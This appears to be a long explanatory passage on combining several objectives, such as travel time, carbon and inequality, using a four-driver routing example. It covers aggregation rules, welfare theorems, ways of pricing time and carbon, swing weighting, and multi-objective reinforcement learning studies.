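A *strict priority order*, or lexicographic rule, compares outcomes on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. The rule picks the even split if time comes first, and the outcome with everyone on the shortcut if carbon comes first. If equality comes first, those two outcomes tie, so the second measure decides between them.

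This rule needs no weights, so it appeals to a council that can't agree on any. But in effect it makes the first measure infinitely more valuable than the second. A city that put time first would accept any amount of carbon to save one second of driving. The lower priorities also seldom matter, because they only break ties, and exact ties are rare in real measurements. The usual fix is to treat the first priority as satisfied once it is good enough. If the city accepts any total up to 270 minutes and then minimises carbon, it gets the mixed assignment, but the 270 minutes is again a limit, with the same drawbacks.

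### The smallest worst shortfall

The *Chebyshev* rule looks at how far an outcome falls short of the best available value on each measure, and chooses the outcome whose worst shortfall is smallest. Minutes and kilograms aren't comparable, so the designer first divides each shortfall by the measure's range:

$$\min_x \max_j \; \lambda_j \, \frac{m_j(x) - m_j^{\text{best}}}{m_j^{\text{worst}} - m_j^{\text{best}}}$$

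Here $m_j(x)$ is the value of measure $j$ in outcome $x$, and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. In the table, time ranges from 260 to 320 minutes and carbon from 8 to 16 kilograms.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Time shortfall | Carbon shortfall | Worst, equal weights | Worst, carbon weighted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even split) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 (mixed assignment) | 0.17 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 1 |
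| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.58 | **0.58** |
| 4 (all on the shortcut) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the Chebyshev rule picks the mixed assignment. It puts three drivers on the shortcut if carbon counts twice as much as time, and one driver if time counts five times as much as carbon. The rule can therefore find the outcomes that a weighted sum skips, and it would also find the taxi's balanced option.

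Its weights are harder to interpret, because they depend on the ranges, and the ranges depend on which outcomes the designer includes. The ranges above use only the five outcomes in the table. The slowest of the 30 wasteful combinations puts all four drivers on S-A-E, which takes 340 minutes. If the designer includes it, the time range grows from 60 minutes to 80, and the time shortfall for three drivers on the shortcut drops from 0.58 to 0.44. With equal weights, adding this outcome, which nobody would choose, changes the winner from the mixed assignment to three drivers on the shortcut. A weighted sum of raw minutes and kilograms doesn't have this problem.

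### How a weight on inequality removes the compromise

Now the city adds its third value. If $I$ is inequality in minutes, as in the first table, and $v$ is its weight, the weighted sum becomes

$$S = T + wC + vI$$

With $v = 1$, a minute of inequality counts as much as a minute of driving. The even split then scores $260 + 16w$, the mixed assignment $300 + 12w$, and everyone on the shortcut $320 + 8w$. At $w = 7.5$, the even split and everyone on the shortcut both score 380, while the mixed assignment scores 390. The mixed assignment is worse than at least one of the other two at every carbon weight, so a city that raises its carbon weight from 7.4 to 7.6 minutes switches from no drivers on the shortcut to all four.

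This follows from comparing the mixed assignment with the average of the two extremes, which has 290 minutes of driving, 12 kilograms of emissions and no inequality. The mixed assignment also emits 12 kilograms, but it saves 20 minutes of driving and adds 30 of inequality, so it scores better than the average only if $30v < 20$, or $v < 2/3$. Above 2/3, it scores worse than the average. At least one extreme must score as well as the average, so that extreme scores better than the mixed assignment whatever a kilogram is worth. As $v$ rises from 0 to 2/3, the range of carbon weights for which the mixed assignment scores best shrinks from 2.5–12.5 to nothing.

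The options with one or three drivers on the shortcut no longer even tie, because each has more inequality than the average of its two neighbouring options. The Chebyshev rule, however, picks the option with three drivers when all three measures are scaled to their ranges and weighted equally. That option's worst shortfall is 0.64.

A council might welcome the jump if it thinks a 15-minute gap between drivers is bad enough to justify it. But under this rule, caring more about carbon won't move cars onto the shortcut a few at a time, as the council may have expected.

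### Taking turns and the order of averaging

The mixed assignment can win again if the drivers take turns on the slow routes. Its inequality is still 30 minutes on any given day, but the inequality of the drivers' average commutes is zero. If the city uses average commutes to measure inequality, the mixed assignment scores $270 + 12w$ again and wins when $w$ is between 2.5 and 12.5 minutes per kilogram, as it did before inequality entered the objective.

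The two figures differ because of the order in which the city averages and scores. Let $x$ be the list of results on a given day and $f$ the rule that scores it. The *expected scalarised return* scores each day and then averages the scores, while the *scalarised expected return* averages the results and then scores the average:

$$\text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] \qquad \text{SER} = f(\mathbb{E}[x])$$

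For time plus inequality with $v = 1$, the rotating drivers score 270 + 30 = 300 by the first method and 270 + 0 = 270 by the second. The scores differ because inequality involves absolute differences. If $f$ only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, the order makes no difference, which is why the issue didn't come up with minutes and kilograms alone.

Rădulescu and colleagues recommend scoring the average results when people care about their average over many repetitions, and scoring each occasion before averaging when each occasion matters in its own right. Their examples are a commuter who has to keep within a monthly travel budget and another who can't be late on any day. They report that most research on learning with several objectives scores the average. On the four-driver roads, suppose that a driver who takes more than 70 minutes loses a day's pay. Under the rotation, average commutes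 are within the limit at 67.5 minutes, but two people lose their pay every day. If the complaint is instead that the same two people always get the slow route, it is right to score the average over a month, and rotation fixes the problem.

For rules that favour balance, averaging the measures before applying the rule always gives a score at least as good as applying the rule to each outcome and then averaging. Suppose a system tosses a coin each day to decide which of two people gets 10 units and which gets none, and the designer scores results by multiplying the two amounts. Each person averages 5 units, so averaging first gives a score of 25, but the score on every actual day is zero. Peng and colleagues point out that a policy can be the best possible by the scalarised expected return, which averages first, and still score zero by the expected scalarised return, which applies the rule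 first.

### Combining people's results

Measuring inequality separately and subtracting it is only one way to care about distribution. A designer can also build that concern into the rule that combines the drivers' results. As with the Atkinson index, let $y_i$ be the time driver $i$ has left from a travel budget of 120 minutes, so that more is better. The three best-known rules are

$$\text{maximin: } \min_i y_i \qquad \text{Nash product: } \Big(\prod_i y_i\Big)^{1/n} \qquad \text{generalised Gini: } \sum_k w_k\, y_{(k)}$$

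*Maximin* considers only the worst-off driver. The *Nash product* multiplies everyone's amounts (the root doesn't affect the ranking but turns the score back into minutes). *Generalised Gini welfare* sorts the amounts from smallest, $y_{(1)}$, to largest and gives the smallest the largest weight. The weights belong to positions in the order, so the top weight goes to whoever is worst off. All three compare one person's spare time with another's. (Rules that use only each person's ranking of the outcomes run into Arrow's impossibility theorem, discussed later.)

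*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Siddique and Weng, 2020) sets three requirements for a fair rule. The score should stay the same when two people swap results. It should rise when someone becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off. It should also rise when some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order, which economists call a Pigou-Dalton transfer. The plain mean fails the third requirement because a transfer leaves it unchanged. Maximin fails the second because it measures only the worst-off person's result, just as the longest commute ignores time that only the faster drivers lose. Generalised Gini welfare meets all three, and so does the Nash product when every amount is above zero.

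The table gives the scores, using generalised Gini weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Mean | Nash product | Generalised Gini | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even split) | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 53.8 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 45 |
| 2 (mixed assignment) | 52.5 | 52.0 | 49.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 46.3 | 45.7 | 44 | 35 |
| 4 (all on the shortcut) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When only time counts, the even split wins under every rule, so the rules differ only once carbon is included. To include it, we multiply each score by four, which converts it back to total minutes, and subtract $w$ minutes for each kilogram of carbon. With the mean, the mixed assignment wins when $w$ is between 2.5 and 12.5, as before. With the Nash product it wins between 3.0 and 12.0, and with generalised Gini welfare between 5.5 and 9.5. With maximin it never wins, and the choice switches from one extreme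 assignment to the other at 7.5. The range narrows as a rule puts more weight on the worst-off, because the mixed assignment leaves two drivers worse off than the others. If a city lets the drivers rotate and scores their averages, the mixed assignment wins between 2.5 and 12.5 under any of the four rules.

The Nash product has its own fault, since it needs a meaningful zero. If the travel budget were 85 minutes instead of 120, the outcome with three drivers on the shortcut would score zero, because one driver takes exactly 85 minutes. It would then rank below the outcome with everyone on the shortcut, which scores 5. With the 120-minute budget, it ranked above that outcome.

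### One argument for multiplying

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, chose a product on purpose and gave their reasons. They trained a small language model to answer questions, with the reward

$$W = \sqrt{UL}$$

where $U$ scores an answer from the user's side and $L$ from the model's. (They call $L$ the model's welfare, but it consists of scores for answer quality, length, format and reasoning.) They wanted a rule that treats both sides alike, rises when either improves and falls to zero if either is zero, so that training can't sacrifice one side completely. They also wanted improvements to the better-off side to count for less and less.

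They place the product in a family of rules with one adjustable number $\rho$:

$$W_\rho = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}U^\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}L^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average. As $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes the product form, and as $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes maximin. Requiring a zero score when either side has nothing excludes every positive $\rho$ but not the negative values, so the stated conditions narrow the choice but don't single out the product form.

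In tests on four sets of questions, the model trained on the product scored higher on $W$ than one trained on an equal-weight sum, for example 0.500 against 0.426 in mathematics. That comparison favours the product because the first model was trained to raise $W$, so the separate scores for $U$ and $L$ are better evidence. The product-trained model scored higher on $U$ in all four sets, though by only 0.002 in one, and higher on $L$ in two. In mathematics, its answers Pareto-dominated the other model's on 106 questions and were dominated on 35. On the other 196, each model was ahead on one score. Human raters also preferred its answers to those of the original model and a model trained on example answers, but they didn't compare it with the sum-trained model, so their ratings don't show whether multiplying works better than adding.

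### Training a program on a curved objective

Reinforcement learning usually allows a program to ignore the past. If the objective is a sum, past rewards add the same constant to every option, so the best next action depends only on the present situation. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows how this fails for generalised Gini welfare, which gives more weight to users who are worse off. For example, a program has given 10 units to one user and none to another, and its last action can add either 0 and 10 or 5 and 5, respectively. With a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off user and 0.2 on the other, the added amounts alone score 2 for the first option and 5 for the second. But the final totals are 10 and 10 for the first option, which score 10, and 15 and 5 for the second, which score 7. The first option is therefore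 better, but the program can identify it only by tracking what each user has already received.

Peng and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. It works backwards from the last step and finds the best action for every combination of situation, time remaining and rewards so far. It rounds the rewards down to a grid to keep the number of combinations finite. They proved that the result comes within any chosen margin of the best expected scalarised return if the combining rule has no sudden jumps and the grid is fine enough.

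The computation grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 grid points per objective, three objectives require a million combinations of past rewards and ten require $10^{20}$. A city could use the method for time, carbon and inequity, but not with every resident as a separate objective.

They tested it on a simulated taxi that served between two and five queues of passengers. The new method scored 7.6 on the Nash product with two queues and 2.3 with five, while the best alternatives scored 6.4 and 1.2. A program trained on an equally weighted sum scored zero every time, because it always left some queue with nothing. On maximin with two queues, the new method scored 3.0, but a simple scheme that served each queue for a fixed period scored 4.1. The new method may have scored lower partly because Peng and colleagues used a coarser grid than their guarantee requires.

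Siddique and colleagues trained programs on generalised Gini welfare in three simulations: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resources, and choosing advertisements for seven products. In each simulation, the programs achieved higher generalised Gini scores than three existing methods but, as with the language model, this was the score they had been trained on. In the otter simulation, one of the existing methods did clearly better on a standard measure of how wide a range of good trade-offs a method finds, scoring 2.82 against 2.22 and 2.34 for two of the new methods.

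They also argue that a designer can find the best policy for generalised Gini welfare among those that win under some weighted sum, which is true only if the program may randomise. In Peng and colleagues' taxi example, generalised Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the balanced option a score of 1, compared with 0.9 for three rides in A and 0.6 for two in B, but no weighted sum selects the balanced option. If it may randomise, the taxi can serve only A on 40 per cent of days and only B on the rest. Each neighbourhood then averages 1.2 rides, which raises the score to 1.2.

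On any day, however, one neighbourhood gets no taxi. If the designer scores each day and averages the scores, the random policy scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, less than the policy of one ride in each neighbourhood. Under that criterion, a coin toss between two policies always scores the average of the two, so it can't score higher than the better one. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether this is a defect.

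### When adding measures is justified

Measures of different values can safely be added if people's preferences meet certain independence conditions, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. When there are at least three measures and no uncertainty, the main condition is that the trade-off between any two of them doesn't depend on the level of the others. A council's preferences violate this condition if it would accept 5 minutes of extra driving to save a kilogram of carbon when all drivers share the delay, but only 1 minute when two of them already have much longer commutes. The council's trade-off between driving time and carbon then depends on inequality, which a sum of separate terms can't represent.

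The condition allows the terms to be added but doesn't require each one to be linear. Suppose the harm from carbon grows with the square of the amount, and the city minimises $T + 0.6\,C^2$. The mixed assignment scores 356.4, putting everyone on the shortcut scores 358.4, and putting three drivers on the shortcut gives the lowest score, 355. The plain weighted sum missed that outcome because it gives every kilogram of carbon the same weight.

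Uncertainty calls for a stricter condition. Compare two gambles on tomorrow's traffic:

- an even chance of 260 minutes with 16 kilograms, or 320 minutes with 8
- an even chance of 260 minutes with 8 kilograms, or 320 minutes with 16

Both give the same odds for time and the same odds for carbon. Adding is right only for someone who is indifferent between them. A person who especially wants to avoid a day that is both slow and dirty will prefer the first. Keeney and Raiffa showed that, if attitudes to gambles on each measure at least don't depend on the level of the other, the combined utility of two measures takes the form

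$$u = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\,u_1u_2$$

with each utility scaled from 0 to 1. The last term represents the way that the two measures interact, and it disappears when the first two weights add up to 1.

### Harsanyi's theorem

For adding across people, the classic argument is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three premises. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, as decision theory recommends. Society's ranking of lotteries does the same. And if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society (a version of the Pareto principle). It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

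$$U_S = b + \sum_i a_i u_i$$

If the ranking must also be impartial, meaning that swapping two people's utilities doesn't change it, then the weights $a_i$ are equal (*Measure of Morality*, 2025).

The proof's central idea is short, although *A Story of Consistency* (2023) describes the usual proof as demanding. By the Pareto premise, society's score for a lottery can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities in the two. Society also uses expected utility, so its score is halfway between its scores for the two lotteries. A function that always takes midpoints to midpoints is a straight-line function, which here means a weighted sum.

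Under the theorem, the city adds up utilities rather than minutes, and these utilities reflect each person's attitude to risk. A driver who prefers a certain 70 minutes to an even chance of 60 or 75 has a utility that falls faster as the commute gets longer. The sum of such utilities favours equal commutes to some degree. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what the philosopher John Broome called the standard objection, that these utilities may not measure well-being at all, in which case the theorem implies little about how to distribute well-being.

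*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) makes the related criticism that, in a simple society where each person cares only about their own money, the premises imply that society must have exactly the same attitude to risk as its members. If drivers were happy to gamble with their own commuting time, for example, the city would have to gamble with it just as freely, although many people would expect a public body to be more cautious.

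### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the premise that society should maximise expected utility. Suppose the city adopts the mixed assignment permanently, without rotation, and the four drivers have the same utility function. Total utility is the same whether drivers 1 and 2 or drivers 3 and 4 get the slow routes. The city could also toss a coin to choose between the pairs. By Harsanyi's premises, the coin toss is worth the average of two equal amounts, so it is no better than giving drivers 1 and 2 the slow routes. Diamond thought it was better because it gives everyone a fair chance.

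Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for society should follow, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than they do in private life. Amartya Sen answered the following year that he didn't believe higher standards meant accepting this premise. The exchange did little to settle the question, since Diamond had disputed whether the premise was a standard of rationality.

A stronger reply is that the city would seem to have a reason to keep tossing. Suppose the coin gives drivers 1 and 2 the slow routes. If a toss is better than assigning them those routes outright, another toss now seems better than keeping the result. The economist Mark Machina answered this in 1989 with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she can refuse because that child has already had a fair chance. Her answer is reasonable,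 but it makes the value of an outcome depend on how it came about.

Defenders of Harsanyi can accept that and describe the outcomes more fully. "Driver 1 takes 75 minutes after a fair draw" and "driver 1 takes 75 minutes because the city chose this" are then different outcomes with different utilities, and the theorem still holds. But utility no longer depends only on commutes, so the designer has to add fair treatment to the list of measures and decide how many minutes it is worth.

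In practice, the city can often avoid the dispute. Under Harsanyi's premises, a coin toss is as good as an outright assignment, so a city that accepts them can still toss the coin. Rotation also equalises the drivers' average commutes, which a coin toss does not. The disagreement matters only when a fair draw lowers expected total welfare, for example if the slow routes would harm one driver much more than another.

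The opposite objection concerns inequality after the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose one coin toss gives two drivers a 60-minute commute and two drivers 75 minutes, while another gives all four 60 or all four 75. Every driver faces the same odds in both, so Harsanyi's Pareto premise requires society to be indifferent, even though only the first leads to unequal commutes. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that what matters is whether people would agree once the outcome is known, and that their agreement beforehand carries less authority. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) finds the same division between Harsanyi and John Rawls. Harsanyi imagined people choosing a society with an equal chance of occupying each position in it, which treats them equally beforehand but doesn't protect them from extreme inequality afterwards. Rawls's maximin rule does protect the worst-off afterwards.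 If the choice is between 70 minutes for everyone and the mixed assignment of two 60-minute and two 75-minute commutes, someone who wants the lowest expected commute chooses the mixed assignment, at 67.5 minutes, and someone who follows maximin chooses 70 minutes for everyone.

These objections apply only where separate people can each have a complaint. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) applies Harsanyi's argument to measures by imagining, for each measure, an agent who cares about nothing else. It argues that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's objection does not apply to these imaginary agents, because they have no well-being to protect. Accepting more carbon to save time is unjust only if it is unjust to actual people. A city can therefore consistently add minutes and kilograms while refusing to add up its drivers' commutes, as the generalised Gini score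 with a carbon term does.

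## Setting the weights

To use a weighted sum, the city has to say how many minutes of driving a kilogram of carbon is worth. If time and carbon are the only values, the choice changes at 2.5 and 12.5 minutes. Suppose one official decides this alone. The official could look up government prices for time and carbon, answer questions that reveal their weights, or look at the attainable outcomes and pick one. On the four-driver network, the weights from these methods can differ more than tenfold.

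### A price for time

If a minute and a kilogram both have a price in money, the weight on carbon is one price divided by the other:

$$w = \frac{\text{price of a kilogram}}{\text{price of a minute}}$$

Economists estimate the price of time from choices in which people trade it for money, like the earlier commuter's choice between a taxi and a train. In 2026 the US Department of Transportation recommends that applicants for its grants value an hour of local personal travel at $21.80 per person. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Riesenberg, 2026) applies this value to a level crossing where 1,000 cars a day each wait two minutes for a train. With 1.52 people in the average car, a bridge that ended the delay would save $403,155 worth of time a year. It would also prevent seven deaths every ten years. The department values each prevented death at $13.7 million, so time makes up 4 per cent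 of the total benefit.

The value assigned to an hour of travel time depends on how, where and when it is spent. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a federal value of $28.20 an hour for personal trips between cities and notes that federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting. California's own figure, $16.45 in 2021 dollars, is almost exactly half the state's average hourly wage. British appraisals raise the value of travel time by 1.5 per cent a year in real terms, according to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change*.

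Valuing everyone's time at one average price is a decision about equity, because people with higher incomes will usually pay more to save an hour. If the city instead valued each driver's time at half their own pay, an hour would be worth 31.25 for someone who earns 500 per eight-hour day and 6.25 for someone who earns 100. Saving the richer driver 15 minutes would then count for more than saving the poorer driver an hour. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Pricing Strategies for Sustainable Transportation*, a doctoral dissertation from Berkeley, defines a "utilitarian" objective that uses each traveller's own sensitivity to time and cost, and an "egalitarian" one that uses the average sensitivity for everyone.

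### A price for carbon

The usual price for carbon is the *social cost of carbon*, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts run a model of the climate and the economy with and without the extra tonne, convert the difference into money, and give less weight to damage that occurs later. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how quickly that weight falls. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage at $120 a tonne with a discount rate of 2.5 per cent a year, $190 with 2 per cent and $340 with 1.5 per cent.

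US agencies had used such estimates since 2008 (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2025), but the transport department stopped on 29 January 2025, nine days after an executive order criticised the method. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, then told all agencies that the cases in which they needed to put a money value on greenhouse gases would be "few to none". Clark also told them not to convert their emissions into dollars even where a court requires them to count those emissions in tonnes. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance revoked a value of $190.

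Clark argued that the uncertainties are too great, and that putting a speculative dollar figure beside more concrete costs would mislead the public. One uncertainty he listed is whether emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists regard as settled. Some of the others are real, including future economic growth and the right discount rate, but uncertainty about a price is a reason to test a range of prices. Leaving an effect out of a ratio of benefits to costs is the same as pricing it at zero, which is below all three of the agency's estimates.

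The federal transport department removed carbon values from its guidance in May 2025 but kept prices for sulphur oxides, nitrogen oxides and fine particles. Caltrans's comparison therefore lists carbon dioxide at $48 a ton under California's values and $0 under federal ones. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting money values on the health benefits of reducing other air pollutants while it considered other techniques, though it would still count the emissions avoided.

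The UK government prices carbon by estimating the cost of the most expensive reductions needed to meet its own emissions targets, rather than the damage emissions cause. The values it published in 2021 put a tonne emitted in 2026 at £264, in 2020 prices. Because this kind of price is derived from a limit on emissions, choosing the limit largely determines the weight.

### What these prices imply for the four drivers

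Take round figures of $20 an hour and $190 a tonne. A minute is then worth 33.3 cents and a kilogram 19 cents, so

$$w = \frac{0.19}{0.333} \approx 0.57 \text{ minutes per kilogram}$$

This is well below 2.5 minutes, so the even split is best, as it would be if carbon were ignored. Emissions would start to affect the choice only at about $833 a tonne, and sending everyone on the shortcut would be best only above about $4,167. California's values give a weight of about 0.19 minutes, and the federal rules give zero. British prices don't change the result either. At £264 a tonne, a kilogram would be worth 2.5 minutes only if an hour of travel were worth no more than about £6.34, and the Department for Transport's value for commuting was about £10 even in 2010 prices.

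So the US decision to drop the carbon price makes no difference to these four drivers. It could matter a great deal for a power station, which emits far more carbon for each hour of people's time it affects.

Carbon savings can count for little beside the travel time saved with them. Christian (2026), in *Resolving the Mobility-Equity-Emissions Trilemma*, simulated tolls in an imaginary city of 100 zones. Christian built the tolls' effect on delays into the synthetic data, so the results don't show how well real tolls work, but the arithmetic is still useful. The tolls cut emissions by 743.5 tonnes, worth $141,265 at $190 a tonne. (The abstract misprints this as $141.) Christian assumed that a car in congestion emits 0.2 kilograms a minute, so the saving corresponds to almost 62,000 hours of driving. With one person in each car, that time is worth about $1.35 million at the federal rate,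 more than nine times as much as the carbon. At Christian's own, much lower price of 10 cents a minute, the carbon would be worth 38 per cent as much as the time.

### Weighting gains to poorer people

*Distributional weights* build into a calculation in money the idea that an extra dollar matters more to a poorer person. If person $i$ has income $y_i$ and the median income is $y_m$, a gain of one dollar to that person counts as

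$$d_i = \left(\frac{y_m}{y_i}\right)^{\eta}$$

dollars. The number $\eta$ sets how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. With $\eta = 0$, every dollar counts the same. With $\eta = 1$, a dollar for the driver who earns 100 counts as much as 5 dollars for the one who earns 500. With $\eta = 1.3$, the value in the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, it counts as much as about 8.

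Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which replaced that edition, a project's social value includes its effects on the climate and on how benefits are distributed. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed firmer guidance to use distributional weights where relevant, but the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* found no major new guidance on distributional and spatial analysis. In the United States, a 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House's rules for analysing regulations, had allowed agencies to use weights with $\eta = 1.4$, but the government rescinded it in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 version.

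Analysts can easily apply distributional weights twice. If people's willingness to pay for time is proportional to their income, valuing everyone's time at a single average price already has the same effect as weighting with $\eta = 1$. An analyst who then applies Green Book weights, with $\eta = 1.3$, makes the poorer driver's hour count about 8 times as much as the richer driver's. Adding a separate measure of inequality in commutes may count the same concern again. A city might want to favor poorer drivers this strongly, but it should do so deliberately.

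Discounting applies the same idea to people who live at different times. In HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the annual rate is

$$3.5\% = 0.5\% + 1.0\% + (1.0 \times 2.0\%)$$

The first two terms account for impatience and the risk of catastrophe. The last term is expected growth in consumption multiplied by $\eta$, which is 1.0 here. It is included because future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound should matter less to them. A review of the rate had not yet reported when the 2026 Green Book came out. The US transport department uses a rate of 7 per cent. In Riesenberg's example, the bridge costs $50 million and brings ten years of benefits, which are worth 1.4 times the cost at 7 per cent and 1.7 times at 3.5 per cent.

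The two governments also use the final ratio differently. The US department gives its top rating for economic analysis to projects whose benefits are at least twice their costs. In its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), HM Treasury promised to make clear that it endorses no such threshold and that a ratio below one doesn't automatically mean poor value.

### Asking for weights

Government prices reflect national averages, and the official may care more about carbon than they imply. An obvious alternative is to ask how important each measure is. The trouble is that "carbon is more important than time" has no clear meaning until someone says how much carbon and how much time. *Swing weighting* avoids this by asking about the changes that are actually at stake:

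1. The official writes down the worst and best value of each measure among the options. In the four-driver table, total time runs from 320 minutes to 260, carbon from 16 kilograms to 8, and inequality from 35 minutes to 0.
2. They imagine an outcome with the worst value on every measure and decide which one they would most want to swing to its best value. That swing gets 100 points. Suppose it is time.
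3. They score the other swings against it. Suppose carbon gets 80 points and inequality 20. Cutting 8 kilograms is then worth 80 per cent as much as saving 60 minutes, or 48 minutes, and removing the inequality is worth 12 minutes.
4. Dividing by the ranges gives the weights. Carbon is worth 48/8 = 6 minutes per kilogram, and a minute of inequality is worth 12/35 = 0.34 minutes of driving.
5. The official checks the result against a concrete trade. Would they really add 48 minutes of driving to save 8 kilograms? If not, they revise the points.

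With these weights, the mixed assignment wins with a score of 352, against 356 for the even split.

The points make sense only together with the ranges. If the council rules out the outcomes with three and four drivers on the shortcut, time varies by only 10 minutes and carbon by 4 kilograms among the remaining three. An official who still thinks a kilogram is worth 6 minutes should value the carbon swing at 24 minutes, more than twice the time swing, so carbon should get 100 points and time only 42. If the official instead repeats the old points because time generally seems to matter most, the implied weight drops to 2 minutes per kilogram and the even split wins, although the official's values haven't changed and neither excluded outcome would have won anyway.

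In a 1993 experiment by Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber, participants didn't adjust their weights enough when the measures' ranges changed. Gregory Fischer found in 1995 that people paid more attention to ranges when they had to trade one measure against another than when they rated importance. Swing weighting should therefore do better than importance ratings, though the official still compares swings by intuition. These were laboratory studies, and an official who takes the final check seriously may do better than the participants.

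### Equal weights are not neutral

An official who doesn't want to express a preference may ask for equal weights, but their effect depends on the units. If time is measured in minutes and carbon in kilograms, a kilogram of carbon counts as much as one minute. If carbon is measured in grams, the same kilogram counts as much as a thousand minutes. Analysts therefore usually rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 first, as the Chebyshev rule does.

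When each measure is scaled over the five rows of the four-driver table, the even split scores 0 for time, 1 for carbon and 0 for inequality, for a total of 1. Putting everyone on the shortcut scores 1, 0 and 0, which also totals 1. The other three rows have higher, and therefore worse, totals.

Suppose an analyst instead scales the measures over every possible assignment. There are 15 if we count only how many drivers take each route. Ten of these are not in the table. Two are mirror images of rows already there, and the other eight are plans that nobody should choose, such as sending all four drivers along S-A-E. These eight plans increase the range of total time from 60 minutes to 80 and the range of inequality from 35 to 52.5, while the range of carbon stays at 8 kilograms.

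| Outcome | Score over the five table rows | Score over all 15 assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| All on the shortcut | 60/60 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 60/80 + 0 + 0 = 0.75 |

The plan that puts everyone on the shortcut now wins outright, although the analyst added only inferior or duplicate plans. The cause is the wider time range, as it was with the Chebyshev rule. Equal weights set a trade-off between time and carbon that nobody chose, and the wider range changed it. Before, 8 kilograms of carbon counted as much as 60 minutes, or 7.5 minutes per kilogram. Now it counts as much as 80 minutes, or 10 minutes per kilogram.

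The same problem arises in larger planning tools. BISTRO, an open-source simulator that researchers at Berkeley built with a team from Uber, tests packages of tolls, bus schedules and other measures on a simulated population. In its 2020 framework paper, Sidney Feygin and colleagues divided each indicator by its value under business as usual. They then standardised the result by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation across a sample of randomly chosen policies. The composite score is the weighted sum of these standardised indicators.

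Standardising is less sensitive to a single extreme plan than scaling by the range, but it still depends on the sample. On the four-driver network, equal weights on standardised time and carbon imply a trade-off of 8.0 minutes per kilogram if the sample is the five rows of the table, and 9.5 if the sample comes from each driver picking a route at random.

The Berkeley dissertation tried various weights in BISTRO to design a congestion charge for 15,000 simulated travellers. Its indicators included distance driven, delay per trip, greenhouse gas emissions, toll revenue and *cost burden*, which is the money and time a trip takes as a share of the traveller's income. Giving priority to congestion could push more people out of their cars than necessary. That made the cost burden considerably worse, because it disproportionately lengthened the journeys of people on low incomes. A charge per mile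 inside the zone did better on every indicator than a flat fee for entering, so a designer could reject the flat fee without choosing any weights.

For San Francisco, simulated with 50,000 commuters, the dissertation replaced the single score with a search for the Pareto frontier. Adding subsidies for shared rides and public transport to the charge improved every indicator except net public revenue. A planner must still judge whether the improvement is worth the lost revenue, but now has figures for both.

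### Choosing from the frontier

Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) built JUSTICE, a tool that offers policymakers this sort of choice in climate policy, and describe it in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They intend it for settings such as the UN climate negotiations. JUSTICE divides the world into 12 regions, each controlled by a learning program that decides every year from 2015 to 2300 how far to cut emissions and how much income to invest. The two objectives are a cooler planet and higher global economic output.

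The researchers put both objectives on a common scale and drew 100 pairs of weights. For each pair, they trained the 12 programs to maximise the weighted sum, and they kept only the 22 policies that were Pareto-optimal. They highlighted three: one that favours the climate, one that favours the economy, and a compromise under which warming reaches about 3.5°C by 2300.

Equity wasn't an objective, but Biswas and colleagues measured it afterwards with the Gini index of the regions' emissions, which on average was lowest under the compromise. However, equal emissions are only one idea of fairness, and measuring them reveals little about which regions suffer the most climate damage or can best afford to cut. The researchers say that fair policy design needs explicit equity objectives.

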